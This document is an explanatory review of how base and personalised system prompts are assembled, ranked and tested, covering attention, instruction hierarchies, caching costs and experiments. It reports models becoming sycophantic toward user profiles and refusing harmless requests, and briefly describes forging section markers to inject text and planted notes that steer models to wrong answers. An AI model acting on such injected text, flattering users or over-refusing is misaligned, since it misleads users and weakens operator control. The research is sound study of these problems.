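# Base and personalised system prompts for language models: structure, tradeoffs and evidence

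## How a base prompt and a personalised prompt are put together

Most AI assistants run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies steer their assistants partly with a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's message and that should govern the whole conversation. A company can change this prompt instantly by editing it, without retraining the model (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026, *Who Controls the Conversation?*). *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that instructs the model to provide healthy recipes. When a user types "What should I cook?", the model suggests only healthy dishes, although the user never mentioned health.

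A system prompt usually has a part that is the same for everyone who uses the product, called the base prompt. It may also have a personalised prompt, which differs between users and which either the user writes or software generates from what the product holds about that user. The base prompt can have several authors. Neumann and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the model's developer writes one set of instructions and the company that builds an application on the model appends its own, often without seeing the rest. Which of the two layers a piece of text belongs to depends only on whether it changes with the user.

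### From messages to one sequence of tokens

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each number into a vector called an embedding and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the decoder-only design that *The Life of a Token* (2026) uses as its reference, the model generates its answer one token at a time.

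The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as opposed to the much larger body of text used in training. The system prompt, all the messages and the model's answer count towards the window. Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of a million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000. Each new turn sends the whole earlier conversation through the model again, unless the product drops or summarises the oldest part, so the system prompt is still part of the input at the thirtieth message.

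Developers send the text to the model as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* distinguishes developer messages (from whoever builds the application), user messages and assistant messages (the model's own earlier answers). It compares developer messages to a function in a programming language and user messages to the arguments passed to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also have a system role. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the system message contains the reasoning effort, background facts such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, and built-in tools. Both system and developer messages are part of the system prompt as defined above. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts collected from program code, found that 64% of them consist of two messages, and that 96% of those are a system message followed by a user message.

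The model receives messages from all roles as a single sequence of tokens. In OpenAI's example for gpt-oss, the system message contains the model's identity and the date, the developer message contains an instruction to answer in riddles, and the user message contains a question about the weather in San Francisco. A small program joins the three into one string, with markers around each to show its role and another marker to open the assistant's turn, then converts the string into tokens. The markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries that the model learns to parse as structure. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families use entirely different tokens for the same role.

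### A notation for the two layers

Let b be the base prompt, u the personalised prompt, h the conversation so far and x the user's new message. The response y is then a draw from a probability distribution:

π(y | b, u, h, x)

Here π stands for the model. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is a product. If c is the single token sequence that the software assembles from b, u, h and x, then

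π(y | b, u, h, x) = π(y₁ | c) × π(y₂ | c, y₁) × π(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a response in the same way in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. Each response is a draw from a probability distribution, so the same four inputs can produce a lentil soup on one attempt and a curry on the next. The effect of personalisation is therefore the difference between the distribution with u and the distribution with u left empty, and a single pair of answers is weak evidence of that difference.

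The notation doesn't specify how u is produced. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls this step an adaptation function. The function takes the data held on a user, a query derived from the new message and an optional parameter, and returns the material that goes into the prompt. If the function searches old documents, u can change with every message, but if u is text the user typed into a settings page, it stays the same until the user edits it.

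### Where the personalised text comes from

Custom instructions are the simplest source because the user writes them and can edit them. OpenAI, for instance, lets ChatGPT users state their interests, values and preferences. With the other sources, software does more of the writing, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes enough published material to show how this works. Two years after 530 people had answered a survey and rated model responses for an earlier dataset, the researchers invited them back to talk to personalised and unpersonalised models.

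One version of the personalised prompt used only demographic data. For one participant, it described a retired man aged 55 to 64 who had never married, had a vocational education and spoke English as his native language. A richer version added the participant's own words and a user profile. The researchers made the profile by giving another model, GPT-4o, the demographic data, the survey text, the old conversations and a record of which answers the participant had chosen and rejected, and asking it for a short description in prose.

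The same man had written two sentences on the value of teamwork, neither of which mentioned AI. His two-paragraph profile describes him as someone who values "collaborative principles", wants factual and well-structured answers, and dislikes slang and negative language. Some of this may come from his past choices. But the instructions to GPT-4o included a sample portrait of a man who also values "collaborative principles", likes factual and structured answers, and objects to negative language. It is hard to tell how much of the profile describes the real man and how much comes from the sample. The prompt for the same job in *CARD* (2026) has no sample portrait. It asks for writing style, recurring topics and formatting habits, and forbids the summarising model to invent facts.

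The remaining source is memory, or summaries of past conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation over repeated sessions, used both a survey and a summary of earlier conversations. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the system prompt loads first, and notes that the model wrote in previous sessions load after it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives illustrative sizes of 4,200 tokens for the system prompt and 680 for the notes. The notes cover commands that worked and mistakes to avoid, so they are as much about the work as about the person.

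Kirk and colleagues observe that deployed systems typically put such material into the system prompt. *MIRROR* (2026) instead kept one fixed system message for every model tested and placed the profile or history at the start of the user message, just before the task. The two designs give the model the same words inside different role markers.

### One assembled prompt, step by step

The following system prompt is invented. It has about 140 words, of which some 50 concern the user.

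> BASE INSTRUCTIONS
>
> You are the assistant in a cooking app. Help people choose, plan and cook meals. Give quantities in grams and millilitres. If a dish contains a common allergen, name it before the recipe. Keep answers under 200 words. The section below describes the person you are talking to. Use it to choose content and tone. It does not change the rules in this section.
>
> ABOUT THIS USER
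>
> Written by the user: I cook for two on weeknights and have half an hour. I use cups, not grams. Skip the pep talk.
>
> From the sign-up survey: aged 55 to 64, retired, vegetarian.
>
> From earlier conversations: often asks about lentils; gave up on a risotto because of the stirring.
>
> END OF USER SECTION
>
> Reply to the latest message. Do not mention the user section unless the person asks about it.

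The company writes a template once, with gaps for the user's details. The template opens with the assistant's task and three rules, followed by three sentences on how to use the personalised text. These three sentences are easy to overlook in an experiment. In the templates of Kirk and colleagues, the unpersonalised model gets neither user data nor an instruction to tailor its tone and content, so the personalised version differs in both. The conditions in *Tailored to you* also differ in both data and instructions. Every participant's prompt contains an instruction to tailor the answer if a survey or summary is present, but only the personalised conditions add principles on how to use that information.

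When a conversation starts, the software looks up the user and fills the gaps. Labels mark where the user's material begins and ends. OpenAI recommends Markdown headings or XML tags for this, and plain capitals work similarly. The last two sentences of the base prompt follow the user's material. Kirk and colleagues also put the user's text in the middle and end with a shared rule, a limit of about 50 words. Finally, the software wraps the text in the markers for a system message, adds the conversation so far and the new message ("What should I cook tonight?"), and converts everything to tokens. On the next turn, the base prompt (b) and the user's material (u) stay the same, and only the conversation so far (h) and the new message (x) change.

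Some products combine prompts without using a template with gaps. Msty's *System Prompt Modes*, the documentation of an application for chatting with models, describes three ways to combine a custom prompt with an existing one. Appending puts the custom text after the base. In the cooking example, this would barely change the order, except that the two closing sentences would move up and the request for cups would come last. Prepending puts the custom text first, so the lentils and the risotto would appear before any mention of a cooking app. The phrase "the section below" would no longer refer to anything, and the company would have to rewrite its base prompt. Replacing removes the base altogether. This would end the conflict over cups by removing the rule on grams, but it would also remove the allergen warning and the word limit, and the remaining text would describe a person without giving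 the assistant a task.

Msty says that prepended text gets priority and that appended text may be overridden by the base prompt, but it reports no test of either claim. Others put user material late for different reasons. OpenAI suggests placing context that varies between requests near the end. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, which documents an assistant called Hermes, arranges the prompt in three tiers from most to least stable, with memory and the user profile in the last, mainly so that the unchanging text at the front can be reused. In Hermes, a memory note written during a session normally enters the prompt only when the next session begins.

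### Why the layers have no built-in ranking

The example contains a conflict between grams and cups, and a sentence meant to settle it. The prompt needs that sentence because nothing in a standard model marks the base prompt as more important than the rest.

The reason lies in attention, the step by which a model combines information from different positions in its input. For each token t the model computes a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t, and for the position it is currently working on it computes a query vector q. The weight on token t is

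α_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / Σ_s exp(q · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all tokens s in the input. The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ α_t v_t. Zeng and colleagues set this out for a model with many such units, called heads, and within each head the same matrices produce the queries, keys and values at every position. The weights themselves are far from equal, since they depend on what the tokens are and where they stand. But the formula has no term for who wrote a token.

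The embedding does not mark a token's rank either. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, note that a model starts only from each token's identity and position. The word "grams" starts out as the same vector in the company's rule and in the user's complaint. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, conclude that a conventional model must learn during training to infer a token's role from context. Position is only a rough substitute. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that it encodes a token's location and not its origin, and that markers made of ordinary vocabulary can be forged. For example, a user of the cooking app could type "END OF USER SECTION" into the settings page and follow it with text written as if it came from the company.

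So a ranking has to come from training, which is how developers typically enforce one, or from words in the prompt. Ranking b and u is a little harder than ranking system and user messages. Role markers separate the system message from the user's message, but when b and u share one system message, only the written labels separate them.

A model's architecture can be changed to distinguish between kinds of text. Wu and colleagues add a learned vector to every token according to its source (system, user, outside data or the model's own output), and Zverev and colleagues rotate the embeddings of tokens that count as data. Neither scheme, as tested, has a separate category for personalised text, but both could be extended to include one, since Wu and colleagues allow for finer categories and Zverev and colleagues for further rotations.

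### Soft prompts and preference fine-tuning

A soft prompt can also personalise a model. It replaces the written text u with learned vectors that the software places before the embeddings of the ordinary input. In Kirk and colleagues' version, each user gets ten vectors, which take up about as much room as a short sentence. The system builds them as a weighted mix of ten shared components, so it stores only ten numbers about each user. A new user with no ratings gets a generic set.

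Preference fine-tuning leaves the input alone and changes π itself. The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, y₁ preferred and y₂ rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model's weights to reduce

−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

where π₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the new model may drift from the old. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to where it started, and the rejected one less so. Trained on the pooled ratings of many people, this yields one model for everybody. Kirk and colleagues also trained a version that learned the soft prompts and the new weights together.

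In either case, the user can no longer inspect the result. Someone who finds "gave up on a risotto" in a personalised prompt written in words can ask for its removal, but a soft prompt would spread that fact over ten numbers that nobody can read.

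## The case for two layers and its predicted costs

A two-layer prompt lets a company adapt its assistant to different people without the expense of retraining the model for each of them, or the loss of control that would come from letting each of them write the whole system prompt. The company behind the cooking app wants every user to see a warning about allergens such as peanuts before the recipe, so that rule goes into the base prompt. Tone goes into the personalised prompt because the company has little reason to care whether a particular user gets a pep talk.

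### The aims of the split

Hundreds of millions of people with different values and conversational norms use language models shaped by a small number of developers. In a 2024 article on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalised alignment (alignment means making a model act on people's values or preferences), Hannah Rose Kirk and three co-authors gave this as a reason to personalise models, which could make them more useful and less culturally uniform. They also warned that personalisation without limits could lead to mass profiling, reinforce biases and expose vulnerable people to exploitation, but they did not settle who should set the limits.

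Under a two-layer prompt, the company sets the limits and the user chooses within them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar argument about model behaviour in general. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI wants a fairly small set of rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. For example, a user can set aside the default against abuse by asking the model to roast them, but cannot override the rule against helping to make a bomb.

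Prompts are also quick to change. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues note that OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt after the model became more sycophantic (too flattering and agreeable), to reduce the harm while it worked on the model. But a bad edit takes effect just as quickly. In July 2025 xAI's assistant Grok adopted racist personas, which xAI attributed to unauthorised changes to its prompt. That month xAI deleted an instruction welcoming "politically incorrect" claims and added a similar one three days later. Neumann and colleagues also note that developers rarely report systematic tests of their prompts, so it's often unclear whether an edit has worked.

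Another advantage is that people can read and edit written instructions. A company's lawyer can check a base prompt, and a user can change "vegetarian" to "vegan" in a settings page. This only helps people who have access to the text, and users usually can't open the base prompt. People also can't tell from reading a prompt how the model will respond to it.

All of this assumes that the layers don't interfere with each other much. Take a rule r in the base prompt. For the split to work as intended, the model should follow r about as often with the personalised prompt u as with no personalised prompt at all:

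P(y follows r | b, u, h, x) ≈ P(y follows r | b, ∅, h, x)

If this holds for every u, the company can test its base prompt once and rely on the result for a million users. Nothing in the attention mechanism guarantees this, and without it the company in effect has a million different system prompts, of which it has tested one.

### Who may override whom

Companies that train models have published rankings to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) has five levels, and instructions at a higher level override those below. The example about swearing comes from the Model Spec, and the others are invented.

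| Level | Source of the instructions | Example in the cooking app |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec alone | No help with poisoning a guest |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | No cocktail recipes for users under 18 |
| Developer | The company that builds the application, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Quantities in grams |
| User | The person using it, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | "Give me cups" |
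| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Model Spec | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

Web pages, tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's summary, in which the company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

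A user's standing preferences have no level of their own in this list. Their authority depends partly on whether the user stated them. An explicit request can override a user-level default, but a user's history can override only a guideline. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI commits to never letting personalisation override anything above the guideline level. It encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

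The 2026 version is more specific about memory. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it concluded, and it shouldn't treat a one-off request as a permanent preference. In the cooking app, the model would therefore follow "no pulses tonight" even if it had inferred "often asks about lentils", and it wouldn't conclude from one abandoned risotto that the user always dislikes recipes that need stirring.

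The authority of the user's text also depends on where the software puts it. Under the 2025 rules, an instruction has the authority of the message that contains it, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one of equal authority. The cooking app puts the company's rules and the user's custom instructions in the same message. On a literal reading, "I use cups, not grams" would then have the company's authority and would override the earlier rule on grams. OpenAI surely doesn't intend this, and it tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as the wording. If the software instead marks the user's words as quoted text, they have only the authority that the surrounding prompt gives them. "Use it to choose content and tone" gives them some authority, and "It does not change the rules in this section" limits it.

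Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the companies that build on the model), then to users, roughly in that order. The order isn't strict. For instance, an operator can restrict what users may change, but can't stop Claude from telling users what it is unable to help with. The constitution has no separate rank for standing preferences. It generally treats the system prompt as the operator's channel, so custom instructions that software pastes there reach the model as if the operator had written them. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, which suggests that Claude would have to settle many conflicts between the layers by judgement.

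These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the rankings are weak evidence of how a deployed assistant behaves.

### Hidden text, responsibility and privacy

OpenAI gives developers broad latitude over users partly because it expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules to lose customers to competitors. But this only works if users can tell where a restriction comes from. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of developer and system messages, and that their goals may differ from the developer's. Neumann and colleagues add that people may mistake the effects of a system prompt for traits of the model. A user who gets only healthy recipes might conclude that the model is bad at desserts, in which case the company that wrote the rule wouldn't lose business over it.

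Companies may keep a base prompt confidential because disclosure can help people get around safety rules and can reveal the company's methods. Some publish parts of their prompts anyway. Others tell the model to refuse questions about its prompt, and Neumann and colleagues point out in *Position is Power* that this makes the model's own account of the prompt unreliable. The 2026 Model Spec calls for more openness about the personal layer. According to Cornelißen, models should answer fully and correctly when asked how they used context, and users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. That standard is demanding because a user would normally need to see both answers to know.

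Layering also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose the cooking app recommends a noodle dish without the sesame warning. The company had written an allergen rule, but the user wrote "Skip the pep talk", the summarising model turned this into "dislikes any text before the recipe", and the answering model followed the summary. Each contribution looks reasonable alone, and Neumann and colleagues argue that, depending on the supply chain, no single party may be well placed to understand the full set of instructions. A company that kept a record of each assembled prompt could trace this mistake, but it still couldn't see what the model's developer had added, and the user would see even less.

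The privacy objection is mostly to personalisation in general, since a soft prompt would hold the same facts. But written profiles have their own problem, because the software may insert the whole profile into every conversation, relevant or not. A user who mentions coeliac disease to the cooking app has given it health data, which European law specially protects. Neumann and colleagues also raise discrimination law, because a model that knows someone's religion or ethnicity may treat that person differently.

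Cornelißen describes OpenAI's answer, a principle called contextual integrity, which holds that information appropriate in one setting may be inappropriate in another. In the Model Spec's example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant. If she later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, the draft mustn't reveal this. The example is sensible, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, which seems fair here. A harder case would be a request for an email to her manager explaining why she can't travel in March.

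### Competition for the model's attention

The remaining, technical objection is that adding a profile reduces the attention given to the base prompt. Attention weights add up to one, so each new token takes some weight from the others. Suppose the allergen rule takes up 20 tokens of a 10,000-token base prompt and, unrealistically, every token gets equal weight. The rule then gets 0.2% of the total. A 600-token profile reduces this to 0.19%, and another 100,000 tokens of conversation reduce it to 0.018%.

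On this simple account, the profile hardly dilutes the attention given to the rule, while the conversation dilutes it about tenfold. But the conversation's effect may also be modest, because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores q · k_t / √d. The rule's tokens could make up for the tenfold dilution if their scores rose by about 2.3, and a model that has learned to attend to allergen rules when writing a recipe might easily raise them that much. The arithmetic shows that dilution is possible but gives little indication of its size in a trained model.

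Interference seems a more serious worry than prompt length for the personalised layer. A profile covers some of the same things as the base prompt, such as units, response length and tone, and some of its instructions conflict with that prompt. Six hundred tokens of conflicting instructions could do more damage than several thousand tokens of unrelated text. An experiment that only adds more profile text changes both length and content, so it cannot separate their effects.

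### Prompt caching and the order of the layers

Cost gives companies a reason to put the base prompt first. Before it answers, a model has to compute key and value vectors for every token in the prompt. In a decoder-only model, these depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it. If two requests begin with the same 10,000 tokens, the vectors for those tokens are the same too, so the provider can store and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. From the first token that differs, the model has to process everything afresh, even later text that is identical word for word, because the text before it has changed.

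Suppose a base prompt has 10,000 tokens, a profile has 600, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. If the base comes first, a new user's request costs as much as 10,000 × 0.1 + 600 = 1,600 ordinary input tokens. If the profile comes first, the prompt differs from the cached text at the start, so none of it can be reused and the request costs as much as 600 + 10,000 = 10,600 tokens. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens, the difference of 9,000 tokens is 1.8 cents per request, or $18,000 per million requests.

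This overstates the difference for long conversations. When the same user sends a second message, the whole system prompt matches the previous request in either order, so the provider can reuse all of it:

| Order | First message | Each later message | Ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base first | 1,600 | 1,060 | 11,140 |
| Profile first | 10,600 | 1,060 | 20,140 |

Putting the profile first costs 6.6 times as much as putting the base prompt first for a single question, and 1.8 times as much over ten messages. These figures assume that the provider has already stored the base prompt and that nothing expires between messages. They exclude the messages and answers, which cost the same in either order.

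In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both charged a tenth of the normal price for cached input on their main models, though some older OpenAI models had smaller discounts. If cached input were half price, the first message would cost as much as 5,600 full-price tokens with the base first, still well below the 10,600 with the profile first. Anthropic also charged 25% extra to store text for five minutes, which would raise the first message to 1,750 with the base first and 13,250 with the profile first. Written profiles still add to the cost even with caching. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, personalised prompting used 38 times as many tokens when answering as fine-tuning did.

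The cheapest order puts the user's text after the company's rules, which is the stronger position if models favour later instructions. A company can repeat its most important rules after the profile. A 100-token reminder would increase the first message from 1,600 to 1,700 tokens, so caching is a weak reason to leave it out.

### Predictions

The arguments for and against layering make claims that experiments can check:

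- If the layers are separable, adding a profile will change tone and content and leave compliance with the base prompt where it was. A drop in allergen warnings among users who ask for brevity would count against this.
- Irrelevant personal details should make no difference. Being retired might affect how much time someone has to cook, but it shouldn't affect whether the recipe works. Moving the same detail from the system prompt to the user's message shouldn't change the answer much either.
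- Responses that follow every instruction should become rarer as instructions accumulate, even if the model remains good at each one. If it follows each instruction 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow ten at once in 82% of responses and thirty in 55%.
- If dilution is the main problem, irrelevant filler will weaken the base prompt about as much as a profile of the same length. If interference is the main problem, the profile will do more harm, and conflicting preferences will do the most.
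- A model that has learned a ranking will give the same layer priority when the two swap places. If the winner changes with the order, position is doing at least some of the work.
- People who don't know which assistant is personalised should prefer the one that is. Preferences they wrote themselves should help more than those that software inferred, at least if the inferences are as unreliable as critics fear. A higher rating alone wouldn't settle whether personalisation serves them better, since people may also reward flattery.

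## Experiments on what each layer changes in the answers

The simplest way to find out what a layer does is to change it, keep the other inputs fixed, including the user's question, and compare the answers. Researchers test the base prompt by comparing π(y | b, u, h, x) with π(y | b′, u, h, x), and test the personalised prompt by replacing u instead. Because they control all the inputs, they can collect millions of answers without involving users.

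Testing one layer means keeping the rest of the input fixed, which takes some care. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the system prompt either contains a one-paragraph user profile or is missing, and the test question is always alone in the last message. This prevents the software from merging the question with earlier text from the same role, which would change the question along with the context. The comparison still changes two things, because removing the profile also removes the system prompt.

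### The base prompt and refusals

Suppose the company behind the cooking app adds "Avoid helping with unsafe requests" to its base prompt, and the model then refuses more requests for help with poisoning a guest. The model may be better at recognising such requests, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind, including questions about how to kill a lobster. A benchmark that counts only refusals of harmful requests can't show which of these happened.

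Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Discriminability, written d′, and the response criterion, c, are then

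d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that the model is readier to refuse, whatever the request. Here is an invented example with three base prompts:

| Base prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| With a general warning | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
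| With a better test for harm | 84% | 7% | 2.5 | 0.2 |

Both new prompts raise refusals of harmful requests from 69% to 84%. The general warning also makes the model refuse more than twice as many harmless questions as before. It raises z(H) and z(F) by about 0.5 each, so d′ stays the same. Only the last prompt improves the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. Ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) answered 850 requests under these prompts, of which 600 were harmful and 250 were harmless but sounded sensitive. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests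 because of the cost.

The prompts mostly changed how willing the models were to refuse. After allowing for the model and the clarity level, the prompt family explained 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion, c, but only 8% in d′. The criterion averaged 0.553 under the prompts that favour answering and 0.302 under those that favour refusing, and it was lower under the latter for all 13 models. With d′ held at 2.4, roughly its average, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

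Clearer prompts had a similar effect. c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with explicit ones that included a fallback rule for doubtful cases, while d′ showed no reliable change. But clarity may not be the whole cause, because many of the longest prompts mention refusal even when their family has another priority. For example, a vague prompt in the answering family tells the model to be directly helpful, while a fuller one in the same family also tells it to refuse clearly harmful requests.

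Differences between models were much larger than differences between prompts. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's figure is imprecise because only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were harmful. The main result still held on that set, with the prompt family affecting c more than d′. A company that wants fewer dangerous answers without more false refusals would therefore probably gain more from a better model than from a stricter base prompt. However, the tested prompts were only a few sentences long and had one priority each, so a detailed policy for a particular product might do better.

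The measure also has a weakness, because it counts every response except an outright refusal as a non-refusal, even a question about the user's intent or an offer of safe help. A model gets no credit for asking what the user means by a harmful request, which may be why the clarifying prompts had one of the lower d′ scores (2.28, against 2.46 for the answering prompts).

Gupta and Tanwisuth also used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to sort about 2.4 million answers into six kinds of behaviour. Clarifying questions made up 47% of answers under the clarifying prompts and 32% under the others. The refusing prompts raised outright refusals from 16% to 21%. So a base prompt shifts the mix of behaviours but doesn't fix it, partly by design, because most of these prompts ask for the behaviour only in certain cases. The sorting is rough, since a human rater who checked 105 answers agreed with the final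 label on 69% of them. The automated labels matched 18 of the rater's 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help, so the refusal figures are more reliable than those for the finer categories.

### The same fact in the system prompt and in the user's message

In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues tested whether six commercial models from 2024 treat a fact about the user differently when it appears in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. They told the model in one of these two places that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, such as Christians or socialists, and asked for 200 words on each of the 50 groups. A separate program then scored how negative each description was.

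For each group described, the researchers subtracted the least negative score across all the audiences from the most negative. The average of these gaps measures how much a description depends on who is asking. It was larger with the identity in the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost zero (−0.003) for GPT-4o mini. Within each company's pair of models, the larger model had the larger difference.

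When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists lack the courage to stand up for the nation. When the same identities appeared in the user's message instead, the model blandly described centrists to both users as people who take ideas from the left and the right.

The researchers also asked the models to rank four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ, by priority in each of 40 scenarios. They compared each ranking with the one the model gave when it knew nothing about the user. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the user's identity in the system prompt changed the ranking more than stating it in the user's message. But when the text only hinted at the identity through habits and values, the larger models' rankings changed more if that text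 was in the user's message. The evidence that the system prompt has more influence is therefore weaker for decisions than for descriptions.

The comparison also changed the wording along with the position. The user's message included the statement "I am a Christian", while the system prompt said that the user was a Christian and instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A partisan account of centrists is a fairly natural response to that instruction, whether it appears in the system prompt or the user's message. Some models, mainly smaller ones, misread the instruction and wrote as if they had the identity themselves.

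In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, multiple-choice questions that it otherwise almost never got wrong, and added a note recommending a wrong answer. Ni kept the wording fixed and placed the note at the end of the system prompt, at the top of the user's message or after the answer options. Without a supporting argument, the note caused errors on 10.9% of questions when it was in the system prompt and 21.7% when it came after the options. With a false argument attached, the note did more harm when it came earlier, causing errors on 67.2% of questions at the top of the user's message and 40.4% after the options.

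Moving the note from the system prompt to the top of the user's message, which changes its role but leaves it just before the question, raised errors by only 3.4 points for the bare note and 5.6 points for the note with an argument. *Position is Power* also puts the identity shortly before the request in both conditions. If Ni's result carries over to those older models and to descriptions of people, the role explains only a small part of the difference, and the added order probably explains much of the rest. This is only a suspicion, because Ni tested a single model on a single kind of question.

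Other models do react to the role. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compares an identical block of rules placed in the system prompt and in the user's turn, ahead of the task. With the rules in the user's turn, compliance was 6.6 points higher for Claude Haiku and 8.7 points lower for Gemini Flash, with no clear difference for Sonnet 5. A company can't assume that either placement produces better compliance without testing its own model.

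### Stored profiles and agreement with the user

Claude's descriptions of centrists also suggest sycophancy, since they flatter the politics of whoever is asking. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied how sycophancy depends on context. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models ten new questions. Each question described an everyday conflict with a friend and asked something like "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

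Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a student's real conversations (34,000 tokens on average), and with a user profile of at most 20 sentences drawn from those conversations. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300. The table shows increases in percentage points, estimated by regression.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Increase with real conversations | Increase with a profile |
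|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For the first three models, a profile of 20 sentences raised sycophancy far more than conversations many times as long. Length can't explain that, which counts against dilution as the main cause. Length does seem to contribute to the conversations' effect, though. Random conversations of the same length, unrelated to the student, raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini and 9 for Gemini, close to the effect of the students' own conversations. For Llama, they added 15 points. But Llama produced gibberish with 55% of the random contexts and 38% of the real ones. The researchers excluded those, so Llama's results cover only the contexts it could handle.

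The effect of the profile has the same complication as *Position is Power*. The profile came with a prompt that told the model to use the user's personality traits in its answer, but the real conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction matters more than the facts about the user, and one of their findings supports this. Students rated how well Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini had guessed their personality from the conversations, and higher ratings were not associated with significantly more sycophancy.

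In most tests of memory systems, condensed text has a stronger effect than the full dialogue. On one task in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-8B's sycophancy rate was 35% with one memory system and 25% with the full dialogue, even though the system improved the model's average accuracy. In *PersistBench* (2026), removing the memories from the prompts of five models substantially reduced sycophancy, but the failure rate was still about 30%. Some of the remaining failures are probably due to ordinary agreeableness, which many researchers trace to preference fine-tuning. Some may be measurement errors, since the judge model was given the memories in both conditions and could have marked an answer as pandering to a belief that was not in the answering model's prompt.

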